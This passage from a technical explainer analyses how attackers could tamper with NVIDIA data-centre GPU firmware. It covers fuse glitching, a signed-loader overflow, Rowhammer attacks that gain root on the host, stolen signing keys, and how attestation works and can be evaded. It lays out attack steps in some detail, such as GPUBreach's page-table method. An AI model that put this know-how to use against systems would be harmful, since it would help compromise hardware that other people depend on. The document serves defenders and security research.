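Antipov writes that to restore NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, Kate had to modify the board further and get around a "firmware check". This could mean that the card accepted firmware it should have rejected, which would be a big step towards an implant. It could also mean that genuine firmware checks whether NVLink is allowed on this model, and that Kate satisfied or disabled that check. Antipov's brief description fits either reading. Kate's output shows two cards connected through NVLink, so the link did work afterwards.

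### Are the security fuses within reach?

In principle, someone with physical access could use the glitch to alter the chip's security features. Kate says that the glitch allows an operator to blow arbitrary fuses and that NVIDIA uses fuses for security features as well as product limits. Those fuses presumably include ones that determine which firmware versions and signing keys the chip accepts. However, Kate has reported results only for product features. The fuse settings should also enable video decoding and MIG, which divides one GPU among several users, but Kate had not tried them.

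Blowing more version fuses makes a card reject more old firmware, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants. An attacker would need a fuse that loosens security when blown. Kate writes that several functions give more access when a fuse is blown, but does not say in the summary whether signature checking is one of them.

A glitch that makes the chip read every fuse as zero might get around this problem, since the chip might then ignore its version fuses until the next normal start. To repeat the glitch, the attacker would have to leave the glitching circuit attached to the card, where anyone who opened the server could find it. Researchers have already used voltage glitching on an NVIDIA chip for cars to restore a factory bootloader that fuses had disabled, and they warned that a hidden circuit could do the same in a working car.

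An attacker with only software cannot change the fuses but can change some of the overrides. Even with Heavy Secure privileges, Pry could not change certain memory settings or turn on the memory's built-in error correction. A lock that checks which part of the chip sent the request blocked every attempt. NVIDIA may protect the security overrides in the same way. Pry reportedly described these limits as "no method found", so someone else may still find a way around them.

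The key that Krohn's team guessed adds little here because it only decrypts. An attacker who put a retail chip into its test state would still need code with a valid test signature, unless that state skipped signature checks.

### What has NVIDIA done?

NVIDIA does not appear to have responded publicly to any of the three attacks. Kate told NVIDIA's product security team about the fuse glitch before publishing. Another researcher had independently found the same vulnerability, and Kate cited this as a reason for publishing.

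NVIDIA could fix the loader in a new driver, but anyone who controls the host could still load the old version, as the Switch hackers did, unless NVIDIA also blew a version fuse. There is no sign that it has. Doing so would be awkward for a discontinued mining card whose owners want it to stay vulnerable, but NVIDIA has a much stronger reason to protect the A100.

The fuse glitch is harder to fix because the weakness is in the chip. New firmware might make the attack more difficult, but it can't change the fuse controller on cards that NVIDIA has already sold.

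### Do the flaws affect other NVIDIA chips?

The A100 is the most obvious candidate for the same attacks because it has the same chip. Kate describes the glitch as a vulnerability of the GA100 itself, not the mining card. The software flaw probably also applies to the A100 if both cards accept the same signed loader, but the published demonstrations are on the CMP 170HX. Ampere gaming cards also use Booter, so they might share the overflow.

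The evidence on the newer Hopper and Blackwell generations is thin. King of Computer Media argues that Pry's paper challenges these chips' confidential computing feature, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from whoever controls the host. The outlet reasons that this feature also relies on Heavy Secure firmware, where a similar memory error could let a malicious host break in. But its report mentions no test on either generation.

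Hopper and Blackwell are unlikely to have inherited the bug directly, because they no longer use Booter, but their new code could contain the same kind of mistake. Pry's paper reportedly traces the misplaced canary to the default settings of NVIDIA's development tools for the Falcon, and NVIDIA may have missed unchecked DMA copies in other signed programs, as it did in this one. Pry recommends that buyers ask vendors for security analyses that take DMA into account, which seems sensible whether or not the newer chips have this bug.

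Nobody seems to have published an attempt at the glitch on Hopper or Blackwell. Their fuse controllers may be similar to the GA100's or may have better protection against voltage changes.

### What an implant would still need

The 2026 attacks give an attacker powerful access to a running card, or permanent changes to a card in their possession. To turn either into malware that starts from the flash chip, they would still have to do the following:

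1. **Get the code to start.** The attacker needs a flaw in the boot ROM, a signing key, a way to relax the signature check, or a bug in the signed flash code that unsigned data in the same image can trigger.
2. **Keep the card working.** The implant has to fit into a small control processor without disrupting its normal job. Zhu and colleagues found this the hardest part of their 2017 microcode attack, on a much simpler card.
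3. **Reach something valuable.** Code on the card can probably read video memory, but the host's IOMMU may keep it away from most of the host's memory.
4. **Survive maintenance.** A firmware update could overwrite the implant, and the attacker would have to stop the card from reporting the altered code to anyone who checks.

The first step is the main obstacle. Pry's and Krohn's attacks don't overcome it, because the host sends the flawed loader after the card has started. Kate's attack might overcome it on a card that the attacker has handled, if one of the fuses within reach relaxes signature checking.

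An attacker who already controls the host can more easily keep the exploit on the host's disk and regain Heavy Secure access after every boot. A clean reinstall would remove the exploit, but any overrides might stay on the card until it lost power.

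## How could an attacker reach the firmware of a data-centre GPU?

An attacker could start with a program on a rented GPU, a rented server, a hacked host, the card itself or a stolen signing key. No one has publicly reported that any of these led to altered firmware on a data-centre GPU. The rented-GPU route has become much more dangerous since 2025, because researchers have shown that on some cards an ordinary GPU program can take over the host. But that only gives the attacker administrator rights on the host, and the card's signature checks still apply.

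### A tenant who can only run GPU programs

Cloud companies often let several customers share a GPU. The driver normally stops each customer's GPU programs from accessing the others' memory, but a Rowhammer attack can change that memory without accessing it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row makes charge leak in the neighbouring rows, which flips some of their bits.

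*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such flips on a discrete NVIDIA card. There were eight, on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. A single well-placed flip in another tenant's neural network cut one model's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%. The attack damaged data but gave the attacker no extra privileges.

The same group went much further the next year. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, attacked the GPU's page tables, which determine the physical memory that each program can reach. The GPU keeps these tables in its own video memory, so Rowhammer can change them. The attack works as follows:

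1. The attacker searches video memory for bits that flip.
2. They fill the memory and free chosen parts of it, so that the driver places one of their own page tables on top of a weak bit.
3. They flip the bit, and an entry in the table now points to the wrong page.
4. They make the driver put another of their page tables on that page. They can then edit the table and reach all of video memory.

The search took about three hours for each usable flip. The third step succeeded in 22 of 50 attempts (44%), and the whole attack on video memory then took 17 seconds on average.

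The researchers had left the IOMMU on, so they had to work around it to take over the host. Even when it is on, the IOMMU lets the GPU write to a few buffers shared with the GPU's driver. In one of them, the driver reads messages from the GSP, the control processor described earlier, and uses the length given in each message without checking it. A forged message with a false length makes the driver overwrite its own memory, and the researchers used this to gain root access. The GA100 loader flaw was the reverse, with signed code on the card failing to check a length from the host.

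GPUBreach works only if error correction is off and the attacker has another leak that reveals where the kernel keeps its data. The GPU also needs a reset afterwards, which an administrator might notice.

Two other teams published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in 2026. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, reports more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, an ordinary gaming card, and root access on the host. Their presentation gives no timings. Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, as Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) makes clear by contrasting them with GPUBreach. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* gets this backwards, stating that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled".

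### Getting past error correction

NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC) in July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). ECC stores a few extra bits with each block of data. On these cards it can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. ECC stopped all the attacks above, but it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

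*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated ECC by causing far more bit flips. Memory chips have a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows. Earlier GPU attacks evaded it by accessing decoy rows as often as the real ones. GPUThor spends much more of its time on the real ones. With ECC off, it caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Finding a usable flip and completing the page-table attack took about one minute, down from about 22 hours.

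With so many bit flips, some blocks have two or three. ECC can misread three flips as one, "correct" the wrong bit and let the program continue. With two flips, the GPU detects the error and stops all its programs, but only after about 10 milliseconds. GPUThor can exploit both cases on an RTX A6000 with ECC on. The triple-flip attack gained root on the host even with the IOMMU on. Double flips left too little time for the GPUBreach method, so the double-flip attack needs the IOMMU to be off.

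| Attack | Card | ECC | IOMMU | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Damaged neural networks | About 30 minutes per model, after the search |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root on the host | 3 hours' search per usable flip, then 17 seconds to control video memory |
| *GeForge* | RTX 3060 | Off | Off | Root on the host | Not reported |
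| *GPUThor*, triple flip | RTX A6000 | On | On | Root on the host | 4 days' search, then under 2 minutes to control memory |
| *GPUThor*, double flip | RTX A6000 | On | Off | Root on the host | 4 days' search, then under 2 minutes to control memory |

The result with both protections on depends on a single triple flip on one card, but the team had searched only four memory banks, about half a gigabyte of the card's 48 GB, so a patient attacker would probably find more. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack gained root on four card models with ECC on, but the paper claims this only for the A6000. The other three cards were rented, and the provider did not let the researchers turn ECC on.

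NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, the advice is to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips. The Next Web reported that the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, so others can probably use it by now.

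### Does Rowhammer work on server GPUs?

Nobody has publicly shown Rowhammer bit flips in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of NVIDIA's server GPUs. All the successful attacks used cards with GDDR6 memory. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100. Even with a much stronger method, *GPUThor* found none on an A30, a server card with the same GA100 chip. It also found none on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards without HBM.

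This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the GPUThor team tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards and had developed its patterns on GDDR6, not on the HBM that the A30 uses. *GPUHammer* also notes that the A100's memory chips have their own error correction, which can hide single bit flips.

According to the paper, the A100's error correction has the same weakness to triple bit flips, so an attack could succeed if someone found a way to cause them. The Next Web repeats a report that the attack can still work on the A100, which goes further than the paper does.

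Server GPUs also have better ways to separate tenants. MIG gives each tenant of a divided GPU separate memory channels, which should prevent an attacker from hammering rows next to another tenant's data. The GPUBreach paper lists MIG's effect on its attack as unknown.

However, MIG leaks some information. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each part of the host's memory and moves the most used parts closer to the GPU. All the MIG partitions share one set of counters, so one tenant's activity affects how quickly another tenant's data moves.

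Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could use this to exchange about 8,500 bits per second. A spy could also distinguish between AI models that another tenant was running, with around 90% accuracy, and estimate the length of a prompt to within about five tokens on average. But PAGE404 does not let the spy read another tenant's memory directly, write to it or gain privileges. NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue. PAGE404 could at most help someone who wants to alter firmware choose a target.

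### What these attacks leave on the card

None of the Rowhammer papers reports writing malicious firmware. GPUBreach changes a buffer in the host's memory to forge messages that appear to come from the GSP's firmware, but it doesn't change the GSP's own code.

Rowhammer might conceivably let an attacker alter the protected region of video memory. That region should block ordinary reads and writes, but Rowhammer needs access only to neighbouring rows, so an attacker who controlled those rows might flip bits inside it. Nobody seems to have reported this. It would change only the running copy of whatever was there, and the original would load again after a reset or power cut.

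An ordinary GPU program can already make one lasting change to a card, by causing it to retire memory rows. When ECC finds an error that it cannot correct, the card permanently replaces the affected row with a spare. Each bank has only eight spares. On the RTX A6000, GPUThor used up all eight in one bank within 18 hours, and the card then flagged itself as defective. The record of retired rows survives a reboot, but it is written by genuine firmware for maintenance. An attacker can ruin a card this way but can't use the record to store malware.

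### A tenant with a whole server

Some customers rent an entire physical server, known as "bare metal". They have root from the start, without needing Rowhammer, so they can load their own drivers, send signed programs to the GPU's control processors and try to rewrite its flash chip. An implant would let them attack whoever rents the server next.

A tenant who rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU may have almost as much control over the card, since the GPU's driver runs inside that machine. Providers can restrict this control. GPUThor, for example, lacked the permissions needed to identify the maker of the memory chips on its rented GPUs.

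Firmware changes can survive after a customer returns a rented bare-metal server, as the security company Eclypsium showed in 2019 with a component other than the GPU. It rented a server from IBM's cloud and made a harmless change to the firmware of the management controller, a small computer for remote administration. It then returned the server and rented the same one again. IBM had removed a user account that Eclypsium had added, but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by rewriting this firmware with a factory image between customers.

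Other providers have built similar protections into their servers. Oracle describes a separate security card that wipes and reinstalls firmware before a new tenant arrives. Amazon uses a security chip that stops tenants from changing the motherboard's firmware. It is unclear whether either protection covers the flash chip on a GPU, and little public information seems to exist about how providers clean GPUs.

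A thorough cleaning would have several parts, because each removes something different:

- Clearing video memory removes leftover data. In the GPUBreach tests, NVIDIA's software already erased memory when a program freed it, unlike the older systems that Mittal and colleagues described.
- Cutting the power completely should remove microcode and temporary settings, including any overrides left by the GA100 loader flaw.
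- Rewriting the flash chip should remove an altered image.

If the provider restores clean firmware through the GPU itself, malicious firmware might falsely report that the clean image was installed while leaving itself in place. Reading and writing the firmware chip with separate hardware avoids this, but would be slow and expensive for thousands of cards.

### An intruder with administrator rights

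Someone who breaks into a server and gains administrator rights has roughly the same access to the GPU as a bare-metal tenant. So does a successful Rowhammer attacker, if the driver they attacked runs on the host and not in their own virtual machine.

To leave malicious microcode in the card's flash chip, the intruder would still have to get past three barriers.

**Write protection.** Many flash chips have a lock that software can set and clear, and some boards also have a hardware connection that keeps it set. Miners easily rewrote the flash on AMD's gaming cards, so those cards had no effective lock. NVIDIA's workstation cards also allow at least some writing. The GPUThor researchers used a public flashing tool to rewrite the InfoROM on their own RTX A6000, to stop the card from retiring rows during their tests. The rewrite was not part of their attack.

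There is little public information about the write locks on the firmware flash in NVIDIA's data-centre cards. NVIDIA can't lock the whole flash chip forever, because owners need firmware updates. A safer design lets only a trusted component write to the flash, after it has checked the new image's signature. NIST recommends this approach for firmware in general.

Even if an intruder can write to the chip, signature checks should make the card reject altered microcode at the next start, though the card might accept an altered option ROM or altered settings.

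The intruder could look for a bug in a genuine, signed program that starts from the flash chip. An older version with a known bug would also work if no version fuse blocks it. The GA100 loader flaw would not be enough, because that loader does not start from the flash chip.

### Someone who handles the card

Someone with physical access to the card, such as a courier, repair technician or previous owner, can bypass software locks by connecting directly to the flash chip or replacing it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment in transit, adding implants and sending it on to the buyer. GPUs could be intercepted and altered in a similar way, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

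An attacker with physical access still needs a valid signature, but can also attack the chip itself. One example is the fuse glitch on the GA100, whose changes survive any rewriting of the flash. An attacker could also add a small circuit to the board. Rewriting the firmware would not remove the circuit, and a buyer might find it only by comparing the board with a clean one.

Second-hand cards are a particular problem because buyers often know little about their history, and many former mining cards already have modified firmware. Writing the manufacturer's image to the card is sensible and should remove most ordinary modifications, but the fuses or the board could still have been altered.

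### Someone with the signing keys

A stolen firmware-signing key would be an attacker's most powerful tool. The attacker could sign an implant that every card trusting the key would accept, though they would still need a way to write it to the card. Version fuses would not block the implant, because the attacker could give it the newest version number. NVIDIA would have to make its chips reject the stolen key, which might be impossible on existing cards unless it had built in a replacement key.

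The closest case so far is the theft of data from NVIDIA in February 2022. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about a terabyte and demanded that NVIDIA remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining. It then published some of the data, including two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software, along with their private keys.

Criminals soon used the certificates to sign malware, including copies of Cobalt Strike and the password stealer Mimikatz. The certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them because of an exception for older certificates. This helped attackers get malicious drivers into the host's kernel, but the certificates were no use for signing GPU firmware because the GPU's boot ROM uses a different key.

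No firmware-signing key is publicly known to have been in the leak, and hobbyists' workarounds are good evidence that none became widely available. Hobbyists have spent years trying to raise power limits and unlock mining cards, which a working key would have made much easier. Instead, they have had to swap signed images, change settings from the host and search for bugs. Someone could still have a key and be keeping it secret.

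Lapsus$ also claimed to have source code and documents about the Falcon processors. Even without a key, someone could use these to help find bugs in signed firmware, though there is no clear evidence that the 2026 attacks used them.

Firmware keys have leaked from other companies. In 2023 a ransomware group published data stolen from MSI that included private keys for signing its computers' firmware. An attacker might also get a key from an insider, or a government might force a manufacturer to sign an implant. In either case, the card's signature check would work as designed and still accept the malicious code.

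## Would attestation reveal tampered GPU firmware?

Attestation would probably reveal altered firmware on a recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU, if the chip's root of trust is intact and someone runs the check. It is much less likely to reveal an attack on genuine firmware that is already running. An old firmware image with a valid signature can also pass, unless NVIDIA has revoked it.

In attestation, the card sends a signed report of the firmware it loaded to a separate program called the verifier, which decides whether to trust the card. A signature check differs in that the card itself decides whether to run a program.

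### One attestation, step by step

The most detailed public account comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They studied the H100, a Hopper GPU, in confidential-computing mode. In this mode, the customer works in a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the CPU encrypts, and the verifier can run there too. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, a single Blackwell GPU goes through the same process:

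1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the GPU a random 32-byte number, called a nonce. The GPU has to include this number in its report, so an attacker can't reuse a report from before the tampering.
2. **Identity.** The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that links the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. A malicious driver could supply a fake root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
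3. **Report.** The GPU returns 64 measurement records and the version numbers of its video BIOS and driver. It signs the report with its attestation key.
4. **Reference values.** The verifier uses the version numbers to download two files from NVIDIA, one for the video BIOS and one for the driver. NVIDIA creates these files when it builds each version. As NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows, each file carries a signature and a list of 384-bit hashes, with every entry marked active or inactive.
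5. **Verdict.** The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values. One mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists about 30 results that accompany the verdict, including whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging features are enabled.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each chip's fuses. At start-up, the chip derives its attestation key from this secret and measurements of certain firmware, so changing that firmware changes the key. The key's certificate also contains an identifier for the firmware, which the verifier compares with the report. Altered firmware therefore shouldn't be able to sign a report as the clean version unless the attacker has also broken the code that runs before it.

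### What the GPU measures

The name "driver measurements" is misleading, because the measurements leave out the part of the driver that runs on the host. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user describes loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explained that the GPU measures its video BIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the card.

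A back door in the host's driver, like the one Zhu and colleagues built in 2017, would therefore pass GPU attestation. To catch it, the customer also has to verify the software in the VM, starting with the CPU's attestation. Intel describes a procedure that uses two independent verifiers, its own service for the CPU side and NVIDIA's for the GPU.

There is good evidence that the GPU measures at least some fuses, because these measurements once caused false alarms. NVIDIA had repaired certain Hopper GPUs by blowing fuses that permanently turned off faulty memory channels. The GPUs worked normally but could fail attestation with drivers older than 550.127.05, which did not recognise the change as legitimate. Kate's glitch on the GA100 also changed fuses that control memory, so attestation might well detect a similar attack on a Hopper GPU. But newer drivers accept the repaired configurations,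 so a malicious change that looked exactly like a repair would presumably pass.

### An altered image in the flash chip

Suppose an attacker rewrites the flash chip on an H100. The result depends on which part of the image they change.

If an attacker changes signed microcode, the card's own checks should reject it at the next start. The GPU would probably not start properly, so it would produce no attestation report to verify, and the owner would just see a broken card.

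If an attacker gets past the signature check, attestation is the next defence. The hash of the altered code should differ from the reference value, so the GPU should fail attestation. Changing the version number in the image would not help the attacker, because the verifier would then download the reference file for that version, which wouldn't match either.

If the attacker changes only unsigned data, such as a table of power settings, attestation won't reveal the change unless the GPU measures that data. NVIDIA does not seem to have published a list of what each of the 64 records covers, so it is unclear whether they cover such data or the option ROM.

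A failed comparison doesn't show what caused it. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software and malicious activity as possibilities. It tells users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the GPU if attestation still fails. These steps make sense for a configuration error, but a reset could also erase malicious code that was only in the card's temporary memory. An owner who suspects an attack should save the failed report before resetting, and should not treat a successful second attempt as proof that nothing was wrong.

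### An old image with a valid signature

An old, genuine firmware image is harder to catch because NVIDIA publishes reference values for each version. The GPU correctly reports the old version number, the verifier downloads the reference values for that version, and all the hashes match. Attestation confirms that the firmware is a genuine NVIDIA release, but that release may have a bug attackers know how to exploit.

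There are several ways to stop this:

- **Version fuses.** The card may refuse to start an image that is older than its fuses allow. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* notes that servers with Hopper firmware package 1.8.0 or later don't support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. It isn't clear from this whether the hardware would actually block the older version.
- **Revocation.** NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind a reference file, and the verifier will then reject that version. The Python edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch to a version that NVIDIA hasn't revoked. NVIDIA can also place a certificate on hold, which produces a warning.
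- **The owner's own policy.** The report includes the version numbers, so an owner can reject anything older than a chosen release.

NVIDIA can only revoke a version once it knows about the bug. An owner who sets a strict minimum version doesn't have to wait for NVIDIA to revoke each bad release.

### Which GPUs support attestation?

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with Hopper, so the GA100 chip that researchers broke in 2026 is one generation too old to support it. *GPU Claims* lists Ampere as an accepted architecture, but it omits Blackwell, which NVIDIA supports, so the list is probably out of date. There seems to be no supported way to attest an ordinary A100 or a mining card like the one they broke.

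On Hopper, attestation requires confidential-computing mode, which needs a compatible CPU and a confidential VM. Many servers don't use this mode. For Blackwell, NVIDIA offers a library called Corelib that collects the same kind of evidence with the mode turned off.

NVIDIA also has a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which can attest GPUs every day or on demand. According to NVIDIA, the service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An owner of H100s, which are Hopper GPUs, therefore seems to have no routine way to verify their firmware without using confidential computing.

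Fleet Intelligence is also optional, and NVIDIA describes it as software that customers install themselves. If nobody installs it or runs another verifier, altered firmware could stay on a card indefinitely without attestation revealing it.

It is a little unclear how strictly the system requires attestation, even in confidential-computing mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues write that the user sees the result and then decides whether to switch the GPU to its "ready" state. If software in the VM can make that switch without a successful check, the requirement is only as reliable as that software.

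### Security chips on the baseboard

In many AI servers, several GPUs share a large circuit board called a baseboard. Some NVIDIA systems have a separate security chip, or external root of trust, that helps check firmware before a GPU starts. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA engineer, give the following order for the boot chain:

1. The external chip, Microchip's CEC1736, if the system has one
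2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU's own starting point
3. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU
4. SEC2, another security processor inside the GPU

The external chip and the FSP's boot ROM both check the FSP's firmware, so an attacker who found a flaw in the boot ROM's check would still have to get the altered firmware past a chip from another manufacturer. But if both checks rely on the same NVIDIA signing key, which seems likely, someone who stole that key could get past both. The external chip also can't detect an attack that takes over genuine firmware while the GPU is running.

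NVIDIA gives each of these chips its own certificates, which lead back to an NVIDIA root certificate. Administrators can read them through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers remotely. This should let an owner check the chip without relying on the host's operating system. NVIDIA doesn't support certificates from anyone else, so the owner still has to trust NVIDIA.

The network hardware in the same servers also has attestation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of its network cards and a switch chip. The reference files for the network cards include only measurements that affect the device's security. NVIDIA decides which settings to include, and an attacker might be able to exploit one it left out. It is unclear whether the GPU reference files follow the same rule.

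### AMD's equivalent

AMD offers similar features on its current data-centre GPUs. For the Instinct MI350 series, AMD lists secure boot, secure updates and recovery, and attestation of the GPU's identity. AMD says the newer MI455X has a root of trust in the chip and supports confidential computing. It also supports SPDM, the industry standard that NVIDIA's GPUs use to exchange certificates and measurements with a verifier.

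AMD says SPDM helps prevent the use of untrusted firmware. It does so only indirectly, by carrying evidence that a verifier then has to act on. Secure boot is the feature that should stop such firmware from running.

The feature names suggest that AMD's design would handle an altered image much as NVIDIA's does. There is less public evidence that it works, since nobody seems to have published a study of AMD's GPU attestation as detailed as the one by Gu and colleagues.

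### What a passing report can miss

The "runtime measurements" in NVIDIA's attestation report are probably hashes that the GPU recorded when it loaded each piece of firmware, rather than a continuous check of the running code. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware prevents anyone from modifying the firmware between loading and the next reset, so the hashes should still match the firmware that is running.

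That protection may not be enough, because an attacker can misuse firmware without modifying it. In the Nintendo Switch attack, the hackers ran pieces of genuine signed code in an order they chose. Krohn's team did the same on the GA100. The code in memory would still have the right hash after such an attack, so a new report might pass.

Attestation could also miss temporary settings. Pry's attack on the GA100 left its changes in override registers. If a Hopper GPU had a similar flaw, attestation would detect the change only if the chip measured those registers after the attack.

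An attacker who compromised the root of trust, by controlling the boot ROM or obtaining the secret from a chip's fuses, could sign a report that listed clean hashes for malicious firmware. The verifier could not detect the forgery, because it relies on that secret to authenticate reports. NVIDIA could revoke the certificate of a GPU it knew was compromised, but someone would first have to discover the attack by other means.

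Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report. It is the FSP according to an NVIDIA talk, but SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents. The researchers thought the difference did not affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. But it would matter to anyone assessing a newly discovered bug, because a flaw in the processor that can access the device's secret would be much more serious than a flaw elsewhere.

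The researchers also could not see how the GSP hands over to SEC2 during start-up. In another test, they scanned the 16 MB region through which the host reads the H100's control registers. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of those 1,042 locations do. The researchers asked NVIDIA why these locations remain accessible.

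These gaps don't show that anyone can defeat the firmware measurements. The team's security experiments focused on data moving between the CPU and the GPU, where they found exposed metadata and some signals an attacker could alter. They did not report trying to start altered firmware or forge a GPU's report.

### TEE.fail and borrowed reports

In October 2025, researchers showed that a computer could pass NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did this by attacking the CPU, not the GPU (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*).

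The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. They place a circuit called an interposer between the CPU and a memory module to record the encrypted data passing between them. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

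Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted data. Researchers used these repetitions to work out a secret key that the CPU uses for attestation. With that key, they could sign false reports that an ordinary program was running in a protected VM.

A customer normally relies on the CPU's report to know that the right VM is checking the GPU. An attacker who can forge that report can pair it with a genuine report from a healthy GPU elsewhere. The researchers used this method to run two applications without any of the promised protection while still passing NVIDIA's check.

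SecurityWeek wrote that an attacker could extract attestation keys and use them to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. The extracted keys belonged to the CPU, and the researchers did not report extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU or changing a GPU's firmware. But the same attack could conceal a tampered GPU, because the customer would see a report from a clean one.

Intel (2025) considers this kind of physical attack out of scope for its protections, and the researchers report that AMD does too. Intel also indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing CPUs with an update. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from specific CPUs in places known to be physically secure. The risk is much greater for someone who rents a server from an unknown operator than for a company that guards its own.

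Each GPU has a unique identity certificate, so an owner could also keep a list of which GPU belongs in which server and use it to spot reports from unknown GPUs. The list is especially useful outside confidential-computing mode, where malware on the host could perhaps forward the verifier's challenge to another machine without any soldering.

### Checks that don't rely on the card's report

An owner who doubts a card's attestation report can inspect or clean the card directly. The table shows what each step can detect and what it can remove.

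| Step | What it can find | What it can clear |
|---|---|---|
| Cut all power to the card | Nothing | GPU programs, microcode loaded by the host, temporary settings and overrides |
| Read the flash chip with separate hardware | Altered microcode, option ROM or stored settings; an old image | Nothing |
| Rewrite the flash chip | Nothing | Altered or old contents in the areas it rewrites |
| Compare the circuit board with a clean one | Added circuits or replaced parts | Nothing |
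| Replace the card | Nothing | Everything on the card, including changed fuses |

Cutting the power is the easiest step, but a normal restart is not enough because the card may stay powered throughout. Servers can also supply standby power while they appear to be off, so unplugging the server or removing the card is safest.

Reading the flash chip takes more work, because someone has to connect a reader to it, copy its contents and compare the copy with a clean image. Reading the chip through the GPU would be easier, but malicious firmware could return a clean copy. The comparison also has to allow for data that differs between healthy cards, such as serial numbers and maintenance records, so a single hash of the whole chip is not much use.

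A clean image to compare with can be hard to find. NVIDIA's reference files contain hashes of the video BIOS measurements, but an owner may not be able to calculate the same hashes from a copy of the flash chip. The user in the forum thread asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU, but nobody answered that part. An image from the server's manufacturer is probably the best alternative. A copy from an identical card also works if the owner has good reason to trust that card.

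An owner who suspects an attack should copy the flash chip before rewriting it, since rewriting destroys the evidence. Some manufacturers publish suitable firmware images. AMD, for example, released a firmware maintenance package with installation instructions for its MI350P in August 2026. Separate hardware is safer than the normal update tool for both reading and rewriting the chip. An owner who uses the normal tool can confirm the result by reading the chip externally afterwards.

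Changed fuses are the hardest case, because neither reading nor rewriting the flash chip helps. Attestation might detect them on a newer GPU, and an odd model name or an unexpected amount of memory might reveal them on an older one. Otherwise, the owner's only reliable option is to replace the card.

A new card doesn't help for long if the attacker still controls the host, since they could try the same attack again. The owner should clean the host before installing the new card, and also check the baseboard and the server's management controller, because replacing the GPU leaves both in place.
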